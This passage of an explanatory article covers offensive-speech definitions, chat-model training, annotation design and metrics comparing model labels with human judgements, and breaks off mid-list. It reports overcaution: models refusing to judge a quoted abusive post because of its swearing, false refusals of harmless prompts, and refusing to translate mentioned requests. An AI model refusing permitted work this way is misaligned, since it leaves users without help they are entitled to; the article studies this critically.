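# Language models, human judgements of offensive speech and the limits of refusal training

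## Offensive speech and how chat models are trained

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Researchers have explored using chat models to moderate online forums and to keep old people company, and in both roles the models will encounter insults and abuse. Researchers also study whether chat models can tell offensive speech from inoffensive speech as people do, and whether they avoid producing it themselves.

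Suppose a user pastes a forum post about a racial minority into a chat window and asks whether it is offensive. The post is abusive and contains swearing. The model may correctly answer that the post is offensive, or wrongly answer that it is not. It may also refuse to answer, apparently because of the swearing, or continue the post with abuse of its own. *Please note that I'm just an AI* (Dönmez, Vu and Falenska, 2024) opens with a case of this kind and prints real examples of the three bad replies. Falcon-40B gave the wrong answer and the refusal, and Llama 2-7B gave the abusive reply. Both are openly available models from 2023.

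The user wanted a judgement, perhaps in order to report the post or reply to it, and the refusal doesn't give one, even though refusing looks like the most cautious of the three failures.

### What counts as offensive

Offensive speech is language that people judge insulting, demeaning or hostile. It ranges from open abuse to slights so small that the speaker may not notice them. Annotators (the people who label texts for a dataset) often disagree about what is offensive.

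Researchers define offensive speech differently. OffensEval, a competition in which teams built classifiers for the same social media posts, used a broad definition. According to *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), a text is offensive if it contains inappropriate language, insults or threats. Annotators then mark whether the offence has a target, and whether that target is an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation. Under this scheme, a post swearing at a jammed printer is offensive, though hardly anyone would feel insulted by it. *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026) treats profanity separately, calling vulgar or profane text "toxic" and adding that it need not be abusive. A model trained on labels that count swearing alone as offensive may well learn to rely on swearing to identify offensive text.

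Hate speech is offensive speech aimed at people because of a group they belong to. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions from research papers, platform rules, official documents and two chatbots into 14 elements. Four of these make up its minimal definition: a form of communication, a target, some problematic content, and a link between the attack and a characteristic that members of a group share or that others attribute to them. Without that link, the speech is offensive language in general. For example, calling a neighbour an idiot is hate speech if the reason is his religion, but only an insult if the reason is the way he parks.

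It is harder to decide which groups count. The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* names religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender, and leaves the list open by adding "other identity factor". It excludes attacks on states, public officials and the tenets of a faith. It is not a legal definition, and international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019) describes the first OffensEval competition, which counted political affiliation among the characteristics that define a group, so an insult to a party's supporters falls in the same class as an insult to an ethnic minority. Melis and colleagues advise against using a list of protected groups as the test. Such lists vary with law and culture, so relying on one leaves open the question of which groups should count.

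Dataset builders have often been less careful about defining hate speech. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveys 135 hate speech datasets, of which 23 give no definition, 71 reuse an earlier one and 41 state their own. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2025) reports that researchers frequently conflate hate speech with toxicity and abusive language. A score for "hate speech detection" therefore means rather little unless readers know whose definition the labels are based on.

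Implicit offence is conveyed through stereotype, allusion or irony, without slurs or swearing. For example, a manager might politely compliment a colleague on how well she speaks the language, though she grew up in the same town as he did. Researchers call small slights of this sort microaggressions. *SMARTER* (2025) defines the related notion of implicit hate as coded or indirect language that disparages people for characteristics such as race or gender. Implicit offence is broader because it also includes sarcastic remarks that belittle one person for reasons unrelated to a group. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes such forms as harder to annotate, detect and mitigate than open insults. It also points out that an expression may be offensive in one community but harmless in another, or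 reclaimed there by the people it once insulted. Vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to offence, since people can also swear without offending anyone.

### Using a phrase and mentioning it

Text containing a slur is not necessarily offensive, since the writer may be talking about the word instead of using it. Philosophers of language call this the difference between use and mention. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) give the example that "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it. Reporting somebody else's words is also a mention. Calling vaccines dangerous is different from criticising somebody for calling them dangerous, although the two sentences may share most of their words.

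The user in the opening case mentions the abusive post, so a model that refuses to discuss it in effect treats a mention as a use.

The same confusion can cause harm outside chat. Counterspeech, the replies people write to contest abuse or falsehood, has to refer to what it contests and often repeats it. Gligorić and colleagues compared 1,826 harmful statements with the replies to them and found that the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words. A filter that looks for telltale phrases will tend to catch the reply along with the abuse. Journalists, teachers, lawyers and people reporting what somebody said to them also quote hateful statements. Quotation marks would help a classifier, but people often leave them out in informal writing.

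Quoting abuse does not make it harmless. Somebody can enjoy repeating a slur while attributing it to a friend. The writer's attitude to the quoted words separates counterspeech from abuse, and a reader has to infer that attitude from the rest of the text.

### From web text to a chat model

Developers build a chat model in stages, and the first, pretraining, takes up most of the computation. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, explain the procedure. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the quantity to be made small is

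L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This sum counts polite and abusive sentences in the same way. Both occur on the web, and a model that predicts web text well has to be able to continue both. Dan and colleagues note that pretrained models can produce toxic text even when the prompt is harmless. Developers can filter out abusive pages before training, but the filters make mistakes, and Dan and colleagues warn that they can misclassify dialect and reclaimed words.

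*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows how training time is divided between stages, because the Allen Institute for AI published the whole recipe for this family of models. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, and then on long documents. These steps took about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The remaining training, in which the model learned to answer users, took about nine days.

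Those nine days began with instruction fine-tuning. The objective is still to predict the next token, but the data now consist of prompts with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Most examples pair an ordinary question with a helpful reply. Developers usually add refusal examples at this stage, pairing requests they consider harmful with polite refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports, from earlier work, that making refusals about 5% of the examples is often enough for the model to respond safely to roughly 95% of toxic prompts.

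A model trained only on harmful requests paired with refusals may learn the wrong cue, so developers can also add similarly worded harmless requests. "How can I kill a person?" calls for a refusal and "How can I kill a Python program?" for an answer. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, produce such pairs automatically. Their software removes the harmful phrase from a request, translates the remaining frame, and fills the gap with either a harmful or a harmless phrase. From 2,500 English requests they made more than a million prompts in 44 languages. They translate the frame by itself because a highly aligned model will probably refuse to translate the full harmful request, even though a translation only mentions the request and does not use it.

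The next stage is training on preferences. People, or models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for the chat model. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. When the prompt is a harmful request, the chosen answer is typically a refusal. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for European Portuguese trained on 478,000 preference pairs, which included general safety datasets and one made for the Portuguese cultural context, as well as data on mathematics and instruction following. Some developers, including those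 of Olmo 3, finish with a further round of reinforcement learning.

A model may well learn something about offence by accident from preference data. People who compare answers will tend to mark down a rude one, whatever the prompt. It is hard to say how much a model learns this way, since nobody designed the comparisons to teach it about offence.

Recent work has also moved safety material to an earlier stage. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained models on 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or safety text at the end of pretraining, then gave them identical later training. The choice of text changed how much of their refusal behaviour survived preference tuning. It made almost no difference to false refusals (refusals of harmless requests) on Pythia-1B, a small model, with rates on one hard test of 37.8% for web text and 37.7% for safety text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026)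 also intervenes in pretraining, and its experiments use only half of the available fine-tuning data so that the later stage does not hide the effects of the earlier one. This precaution is sensible because it is hard to trace a finished model's behaviour back to a single stage.

### Recognising, declining and not producing

People who call a model "safe" tend not to distinguish between three abilities that these training stages may develop to very different degrees. The first is recognising whether a given text is offensive. The second is declining requests, which refusal training works on directly by fine-tuning the model to turn down requests labelled harmful. The third is not producing offensive text, whatever the user asked for.

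A model could be good at recognising offensive speech but bad at avoiding it, or the reverse. A model that refused every message would never insult anyone, but it would recognise nothing. Another might correctly call a joke demeaning and then write three more like it on request. A model can also respond to an innocent request, such as one for a short comic scene in an office, with a demeaning stereotype. Training it to refuse bad requests gives no protection in this case, because the request contains nothing to refuse.

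Users sometimes want to be insulted. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's written rules for its models' behaviour, gives the example of a user who asks to be "roasted". The model should generally comply, because the rule against abuse is a default that users can override. Counting insulting sentences would therefore record behaviour the developer intended as a failure.

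Safety tests already distinguish harmfulness from refusal to some extent. *WildGuard* (2024) trains a guard model, also called WildGuard, which is a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers. It judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses the same classifier to measure false refusal, the share of 250 safe prompts that a model refuses. These measurements are useful, but WildGuard makes all the judgements, so a chat model can complete such an evaluation without ever having to state whether a text is offensive.

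Dönmez and colleagues state that existing safety measures do not train models to detect offensive speech, apart from whatever happens to be in the human feedback. This seems fair as a generalisation, though there are exceptions. Melis and colleagues note that the instruction data for Flan-T5, an openly available Google model, included some hate speech and toxicity datasets. They could find no clear information about the training data for Llama 3 and Mistral, and the same difficulty arises with any model whose developer keeps the data private. Most models trained directly to recognise offensive speech have been specialist classifiers. In August 2026, Edman and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet systematically explored instruction tuning for hate speech. They combined 36 English datasets, with about 650,000 examples in total, to do so.

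Dönmez and colleagues think the omission matters for what models write as well as for how they classify. They argue that if a model cannot identify offensive speech, "we cannot expect the models to avoid generating it". The question is whether a model must be able to recognise offensive speech to avoid generating it.

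## How human judgements of offence become labels

Researchers test whether a chat model recognises offensive speech as people do by comparing its answers with people's labels. To create those labels, someone has to decide which posts to collect, whom to ask about them, how to word the question, which answers to allow and how to combine them. Any of these decisions can change whether a post is labelled "offensive".

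In *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) documented how they built a corpus of the same name, which contains 44,671 English posts from social media. Annotators said whether each post was offensive, whether its author meant to offend, which group it targeted and what stereotype it implied. The corpus covers implicit offence as well as open abuse. One example is the remark that "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which contains no rude words but from which most listeners will infer that women are less qualified.

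### Choosing the posts and the annotators

Sap and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 4% of online text is toxic, so a random sample would waste most of the annotators' time. They instead collected posts from places where offence is common, including three Reddit forums for deliberately offensive jokes and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They added tweets from older abuse datasets and a set of likely microaggressions. Of the annotators' answers, 44.8% marked a post as offensive. Such a mixture is convenient for training a classifier, but the classifier may then overestimate how common offence is and flag too much ordinary conversation.

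The choice of posts also affects how far annotators agree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that agreement can be very high on a dataset of clear hate and clear non-hate, even with minimal guidelines. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, instead favoured Reddit comments of middling offensiveness for their dataset, POPQUORN, because they expected annotators' backgrounds to matter most there. Annotators can disagree about such comments without being careless.

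The annotators for Social Bias Frames came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and all lived in the United States or Canada. About 82% were White and 4% were Black. Three of them judged each post. If the website assigned posts at random and everyone did the same amount of work, the chance that a post had no Black annotator was 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96, or about 88%. Most posts mocking Black people would then have been labelled without a Black person's judgement. Sap and colleagues reported these proportions, but Pei and Jurgens cite a review of 63 datasets on offensive language in which only 12 gave detailed information about the annotators.

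### Wording the question and setting the scale

Sap and colleagues asked annotators whether a post could be "offensive to anyone", because earlier work had found that this wording identifies more offensive posts. An annotator who finds a joke harmless should still answer yes if it might hurt somebody else. POPQUORN asked annotators how offensive they themselves found a comment. The same joke could therefore count as offensive in one dataset and harmless in the other, even if all the annotators agreed about it.

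Röttger and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and giving everyone the same 200 tweets. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful, and agreed with each other 74% of the time. The second group received detailed guidelines and said whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, and they agreed 94% of the time. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and agreed 73% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.20 for the first group, 0.78 for the second and 0.15 for the third. The short definition did not visibly improve agreement, which is worrying because many dataset creators give annotators little more.

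People also answer differently depending on whether they are describing a text or enforcing a rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, collected judgements of 2,000 forum comments. Some participants only marked whether a comment had certain features, and the researchers then applied a rule against those features. Others read the rule and judged whether the comment broke it. Twenty people judged each comment in each condition. Marking features produced more violations on average. The gap was under 8 percentage points for comments, and between 15 and 20 points for photographs of meals or dogs. Models trained on the feature labels also found more violations than human judges did. A platform that trains its filter this way will probably remove posts that people applying the same rule would have left alone.

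Screen layout also affects how annotators label tweets. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five layouts for the same 3,000 tweets. When the questions about offensiveness and hate speech appeared on one screen, 51.6% of answers marked a tweet as offensive and 26.8% marked it as hate speech. When annotators judged all their tweets for offensiveness before starting on hate speech, the figures were 59.0% and 31.8%. With the order reversed, they were 54.4% and 33.5%. Each label was more common when annotators judged it first, possibly because they were tired by the second round.

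Labels from language models, like those from people, depend on how the task is designed. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same tweets under 12 task designs. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design.

The permitted answers limit what annotators can express. Social Bias Frames offered "yes", "maybe" and "no", while POPQUORN used a scale from 1 to 5. *When a Language Question Is at Stake* (2023) describes a scheme with four options that separate offensive wording from offensive meaning. Annotators can then label friendly swearing as offensive wording with a neutral meaning, and polite contempt as the reverse. A yes-or-no question forces them to group each of these with either abuse or harmless text. However, Xu and Jurgens (2026) report in *Beyond Consensus*,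 a survey of research on annotator disagreement, that finer ratings vary more than two-way labels.

### Combining the answers

To test their models, Sap and colleagues counted "maybe" as "yes", averaged the three annotators' answers and labelled a post offensive if the average passed 0.5. A post with two "maybe" answers and one "no" would therefore be labelled offensive, whereas counting "maybe" as "no" would have made it inoffensive.

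Disagreement between groups raises a harder problem. Suppose five younger and five older annotators read a comment full of swearing. One younger annotator and four older ones call it offensive. The table shows what a dataset could record.

| Kind of label | Record for this comment | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | A tie, five votes to five, so the tie-breaking rule decides | That half the annotators disagreed with the result |
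| Average | 0.5 | Whether people were divided or all unsure, if the scale has a midpoint |
| Soft label | 50% "offensive", 50% "not offensive" | Which people gave which answer |
| Group labels | Younger: not offensive (20%). Older: offensive (80%) | Which individuals dissented within each group |

If the researchers had recruited ten younger annotators with the same mixture of views, and still only five older ones, six of the fifteen would have called the comment offensive and the majority label would have been "not offensive". Recruitment would have determined the label, with no change in the comment or in anyone's opinion of it.

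Soft labels preserve more information, and researchers can compare a model's output with them directly, but they need many annotators. With three votes, the share who say "offensive" can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, so one annotator changing their vote shifts it by a third.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Two annotators of the same post in Social Bias Frames agreed on whether it was offensive 76% of the time. Some of this agreement would have occurred even if they had been guessing. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

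α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement was 1 − 0.76, or 0.24. The disagreement expected by chance can be estimated as the probability that two answers drawn at random from the whole corpus differ. The proportion of answers that were "offensive" was 0.448 and the proportion that were not was 0.552, so this probability is 2 × 0.448 × 0.552, or about 0.49. Alpha is then 1 − 0.24/0.49, or 0.51, as Sap and colleagues report. Alpha has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, and a value of 0.51 means that the annotators disagreed about half as often as random answers would have.

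Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is rare. Annotators also said whether a post's writer might belong to the group it targeted, and only 4.6% of answers were "yes". They agreed 94% of the time, but alpha was only 0.17, because most of that agreement would be expected by chance when nearly every answer is "no".

An alpha of 0.51 is fairly high for this kind of work. Sap and colleagues compare their average of 0.45 across all questions with 0.22 in an earlier study of hate speech. But alpha measures only how much annotators disagree, not whether they answered carelessly or sincerely held different opinions.

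### Why annotators disagree

Xu and Jurgens attribute disagreement to the text, the task and the annotator. A short post may lack the context needed to interpret it, and the task's wording and layout can affect how people label it. Annotators also make mistakes and change their minds. In one study that Xu and Jurgens cite, annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some disagreement is therefore noise, but several large studies have also found consistent differences between people.

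In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Those who thought hate speech was harmful rated them as more offensive, with a correlation of 0.45. Race mattered less, with Black annotators rating the posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and White annotators 3.59. Five posts is a small basis for general claims, but a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings of anti-Black posts.

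In the same research, more conservative annotators gave significantly higher racism ratings to posts that contained a slur many Black speakers have reclaimed and were written in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The meaning of such a word can depend on who is speaking, but annotators usually see only the text. To record the speaker's identity, Social Bias Frames asked annotators whether a post's author belonged to the targeted group, but the alpha of 0.17 suggests that they were largely guessing. Black annotators may not be better at recognising harmless uses. In the study of 641 people, they did not differ significantly from White annotators in how offensive they found posts in African American English.

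POPQUORN used 262 annotators who matched the American population in sex, age and race. Their ratings of 1,500 comments had an alpha of 0.29. Black annotators rated the same comment about 0.29 points higher on the five-point scale than White annotators did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated it about 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25 did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly, although women found the anti-Black posts more offensive than men did in the attitudes study by Sap and colleagues.

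Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the comments' scores from an earlier project. The correlation was 0.66 for White annotators but only about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, from which they infer that the earlier annotators were probably White. This inference seems hasty, because the groups contributed different numbers of ratings. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) report in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs* that about 79% of the POPQUORN annotators they analysed were White and 13% Black. At 8.7 ratings per comment, the average comment would have about seven ratings from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. An average of seven ratings is much less noisy than a single rating, so it would correlate better with almost any other set of scores.

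Experts and ordinary raters can differ too. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 Americans to judge the same 350 conversations with a chatbot, and kept the ratings of 104. The conversations came from people trying to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer, and "unsafe" covered misinformation and political bias as well as hatred. The majority verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations, with 30% judged unsafe only by the expert and 4% only by the majority. Majority voting may account for some of the gap, since a conversation that 40 of the 104 raters found unsafe would still count as safe.

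Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) made the widest comparison in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, for which they recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English comments. They grouped the countries into eight regions and found that ratings differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, average ratings ran from 0.80 in both Oceania and the region containing China to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Giving half the participants a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the differences between regions but did not remove them. All the participants were fluent in English, so the study may understate how much the wider populations differ.

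Yet region explained only 0.7% of the variation in ratings and country 2.9%, while differences between individuals explained 39.5%. For example, people who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm gave higher ratings. Group averages differ, but they are poor predictors of what a particular person will find offensive, and a single Brazilian or Egyptian annotator should not be taken to represent their country.

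### Whose judgement should be the standard?

Most datasets label each post by majority vote. Individual annotators make mistakes, and voting cancels many of them out. A filter also needs a single decision for each post, and counting votes equally gives nobody's opinion special weight. The main objection is that the majority may be wrong. Two annotators who have never seen a coded insult can outvote the one who recognises it. Researchers can recruit a more representative pool of annotators, as Pei and Jurgens did, so that recruitment doesn't decide the result. But a group that makes up 13% of the population would still lose every vote in which it stood alone.

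Another answer is to give most weight to the people the speech targets. They bear the harm and are more likely to recognise its allusions. Röttger and colleagues mention a project in which women journalists labelled harassment directed at women journalists. Sap and colleagues want technology to shift power towards the targets of oppression, partly because hateful content can encourage violence against them. But members of a targeted group disagree among themselves, and a few recruits can't represent them all. A natural remedy is to recruit many members and record the spread of their answers, so that no one person decides the label.

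The concern for free expression is hardest to answer here, because if a post counts as offensive whenever somebody in the targeted group objects, harsh criticism of a religion or a political movement could easily qualify. Asking whether a post might offend "anyone" makes this more likely, because it sets the standard by the most sensitive reader. The best reply is that calling a remark offensive does not settle whether to remove it. A platform can accept that a cartoon insults believers and still publish it. But annotators seem to struggle to separate the two questions. In the attitudes study, people who thought even offensive speech should be free from restriction rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.47. Researchers could reduce the confusion by asking separately whether a post is offensive and whether a platform should allow it.

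A written policy avoids relying on annotators' feelings. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive annotation, in which the guidelines state one view and annotators apply it. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions. A policy produces consistent labels, as the kappa of 0.78 showed, and outsiders can read it and challenge it. But high agreement shows only that annotators can follow the rules. The people who wrote the rules may have ignored those most affected, and no policy covers every case, even one as long as the 300-page guidelines that Facebook's moderators were using in 2021. Röttger and colleagues reply that disagreement between annotators is then useful because it shows where the guidelines need work.

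This is a good argument for written policies on a platform that has to enforce its rules. It is less useful for testing whether a model recognises offence as people do, because a model that matches labels based on the policy may have learned only the policy.

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement among annotators is information to model rather than error to average away. Its supporters keep each person's answer, or at least each group's. The strongest reason to do this is that anyone with the individual votes can later work out the majority label, the average or the targeted group's view, but nobody can recover the votes from a single label.

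Critics can point out that somebody still has to decide what to do with the post, and that separate records preserve mistakes along with opinions. There is also evidence that models of individual annotators work worst for the people they are supposed to help. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets, including Social Bias Frames, and found that they predicted annotators less accurately if those annotators tended to disagree with others. The number of answers an annotator had given made no significant difference, so collecting more from each dissenter may not help much.

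Carelessness may explain part of this result, since people who answer at random will disagree with others and be hard to predict. The result is stronger evidence against current prediction methods than against keeping the votes. A developer who needs one label per post must still choose whose votes to count, but if the votes are kept, others can check how many labels would change under a different choice.

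## Measuring agreement between a model and people

Once people have labelled a dataset, researchers can ask a model about the same posts and count how often its answers match the labels. Many researchers call this agreement "alignment". In AI safety the word usually means that a model behaves acceptably, and a model that often matches people's labels can still behave badly.

If a forum's annotators mostly held racist beliefs and rated anti-Black posts as harmless, a model that reproduced their ratings exactly would get a perfect agreement score, and a filter built on it would leave the abuse online. Even with better annotators, a high score shows only that the model labels other people's posts as they do, and doesn't measure whether the model's own writing is offensive. Average agreement over thousands of posts can also be high when the model misses the few that do the most harm.

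*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) measures how closely models' ratings follow those of particular groups, and explicitly leaves open whose ratings a model ought to follow. Xu and Jurgens complain that most fairness tests in this field report gaps between groups without saying what a fair result would be. Agreement is still worth measuring, because a model whose answers bore no relation to people's would not recognise offence as they do.

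### Comparing single labels

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of posts on which the model's answer matches the label. But if only 4% of posts are offensive, a program that calls everything harmless is 96% accurate. Researchers therefore usually report precision and recall as well. Let TP be the number of offensive posts that the model flags, FP the number of harmless posts it flags, and FN the number of offensive posts it misses. Then

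precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the model flags harmless posts, and recall falls when it misses offensive ones. Each measures only one kind of error. F1 combines them, but it does not count the harmless posts that the model correctly leaves unflagged, so a model that flags nearly everything can get a misleadingly high score.

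*Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection* (Draetta, Lo and colleagues, 2025), for example, evaluated five small models on 3,094 individual annotations, of which 1,592 were "offensive". One model, Ministral, had a recall of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.74 for the offensive class. But it recognised only 27% of the cases in which the annotator found nothing offensive, and a program that always answered "offensive" would have had an F1 of 0.68. Averaging the F1 scores for the two classes reveals the problem, since Ministral averaged 0.58 and the best model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 0.78.

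Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two raters, such as a model and a person, and corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of posts on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. For ratings on a scale, Kamruzzaman and colleagues use a weighted version that counts large disagreements more heavily. On a five-point scale, confusing 1 with 2 counts a sixteenth as much as confusing 1 with 5.

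Kappa does not show whether a model is too strict or too lenient. It also depends on how common each label is, so the same error rates can produce different kappas on two datasets. Like alpha, it cannot distinguish unreliable raters from ambiguous texts.

### Comparing ratings and divided opinions

For ratings on a scale, researchers often report the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

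In this formula, xᵢ is the model's rating of post i, yᵢ is the annotators' average rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the means over all posts. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of ratings lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other. A model that rated every post one point too high would therefore have a perfect correlation, but a platform that used its ratings to remove every post above 3 would delete far too many. Correlations, like agreement between annotators, tend to be higher on datasets of clear-cut cases.

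The measures so far compare the model with one value per post. Cross-entropy can compare its probability with a soft label:

H = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

Here q is the share of annotators who call the post offensive, and p is the probability the model gives to "offensive". Suppose three of five annotators call a post offensive, so q is 0.6. The table compares three models.

| Model's probability of "offensive" | Right by majority vote? | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
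|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1.23 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | No | 0.87 |

The models that give 0.95 and 0.60 both match the majority answer, so they score the same on accuracy. Cross-entropy penalises the first for giving a probability close to 1 on a post that divided the annotators, and ranks it below even the model that gives 0.30, which gets the majority answer wrong. Which model is better depends on its use. A filter needs the right decision, while a moderator looking for contentious posts would get little help from a model that gives probabilities near 0 or 1 for every post.

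The lowest possible cross-entropy depends on how much the annotators disagree. It is 0.67 for this post and 0 for a unanimous one. A dataset with more disagreement will therefore produce worse scores even for a perfect model, unless researchers subtract the minimum. Xu and Jurgens also cite work showing that cross-entropy can penalise errors unfairly. In the example, predictions of 0.90 and 0.30 are equally far from 0.60, but they score 0.98 and 0.87.

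When a scale has more than two options, their order matters too. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, use the earth mover's distance, which is the minimum average number of steps each rating would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. In one of their examples, four men and four women rated a comment from 1 to 5. Two men chose 2 and two chose 3, while two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, so a comparison of means would find no difference, but the earth mover's distance between them is 1, out of a possible 4.

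### The human baseline

A correlation of 0.6 with the annotators' average may look mediocre, but individual annotators don't agree with it perfectly either. Researchers estimate a human baseline by leaving out one annotator at a time:

baseline = (1/A) Σₐ r(yₐ, ȳ₋ₐ)

A is the number of annotators, yₐ is annotator a's labels, and ȳ₋ₐ is the average of the other annotators' labels for the same posts. If a model's correlation is higher than this baseline, it agrees with the group better than a typical annotator does.

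Coming closer to a group's average answer than a randomly chosen member does is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose 60% of a large group find a post offensive. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, a random member's answer has an expected squared error of 0.24 as an estimate of the group's 0.6. A program that answered 0.5 without reading the post would have a squared error of only 0.01. The member's error is larger because one person's opinion is a noisy estimate of a group's, not because the member is mistaken.

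*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument formally and tests it on 120 online comments. At least 50 members of each group had said whether they personally found each comment toxic, and models estimated what percentage of the group would find it toxic. A single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five people's own labels. This advantage came largely from the models' low variance and required no special insight into offence.

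Depending on the comparison, the same model can appear to agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, or much better. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), a model and four people judged 168 images. The model's kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, close to the average of 0.53 between two people. Its kappa with the majority verdict was 0.73, higher than for any two people. Leaving one annotator out is fairer, because it compares that person with a group too. But if researchers compare the model with the average of all the annotators, that average includes one more rating than the average used for the person, which gives the model a slight advantage when each post has only three annotators.

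A model that reaches the baseline has only matched a typical rater, so the baseline isn't an upper limit. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) adds a higher ceiling, which is the agreement expected from an ideal model that predicts the population's average view without personal noise.

### Models and annotators across five datasets

Alipour and colleagues applied the leave-one-out baseline to five datasets with 219,359 annotations in total. The datasets were Social Bias Frames, POPQUORN, the attitudes study by Sap and colleagues, and two hate speech datasets (the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and NLPositionality). They asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same questions the annotators had answered. Both are commercial models from 2024 that newer ones have superseded.

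Correlations between the models' labels and the annotators' rounded averages ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. On the attitudes data, POPQUORN and NLPositionality, the models agreed with the average more closely than individual annotators did. On the other two datasets, they did about as well as individual annotators.

Earlier studies disagreed about whose judgements models share. Two used POPQUORN. One found that models agreed most with White and female annotators, and the other did not find closer agreement with women. A third study, using different data, found the closest match with Asian Americans. Alipour and colleagues therefore compared the models with each group's average in all five datasets. Most differences were inconsistent across datasets. For example, the models agreed more with women than with men in four datasets, but more with men in Social Bias Frames.

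Only the gap between Black and White annotators was consistent, with lower correlations for Black annotators in every dataset. For GPT-4o mini, the correlations were 0.42 for Black annotators and 0.47 for White annotators in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and 0.42 and 0.67 in POPQUORN. Part of the POPQUORN gap is probably due to the small number of Black annotators, which makes their averages noisier.

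A second analysis avoids this problem by considering one annotation at a time. The models gave exactly the same label as the annotator in about 60% of cases. Alipour and colleagues used logistic regression to predict these matches from the dataset and the annotator's gender and ethnicity. The regression had a pseudo-R² of 0.015, which means that it fitted the data barely better than one with no explanatory variables. They then added three other factors:

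- Text difficulty is higher when annotators' answers spread more evenly across the options.
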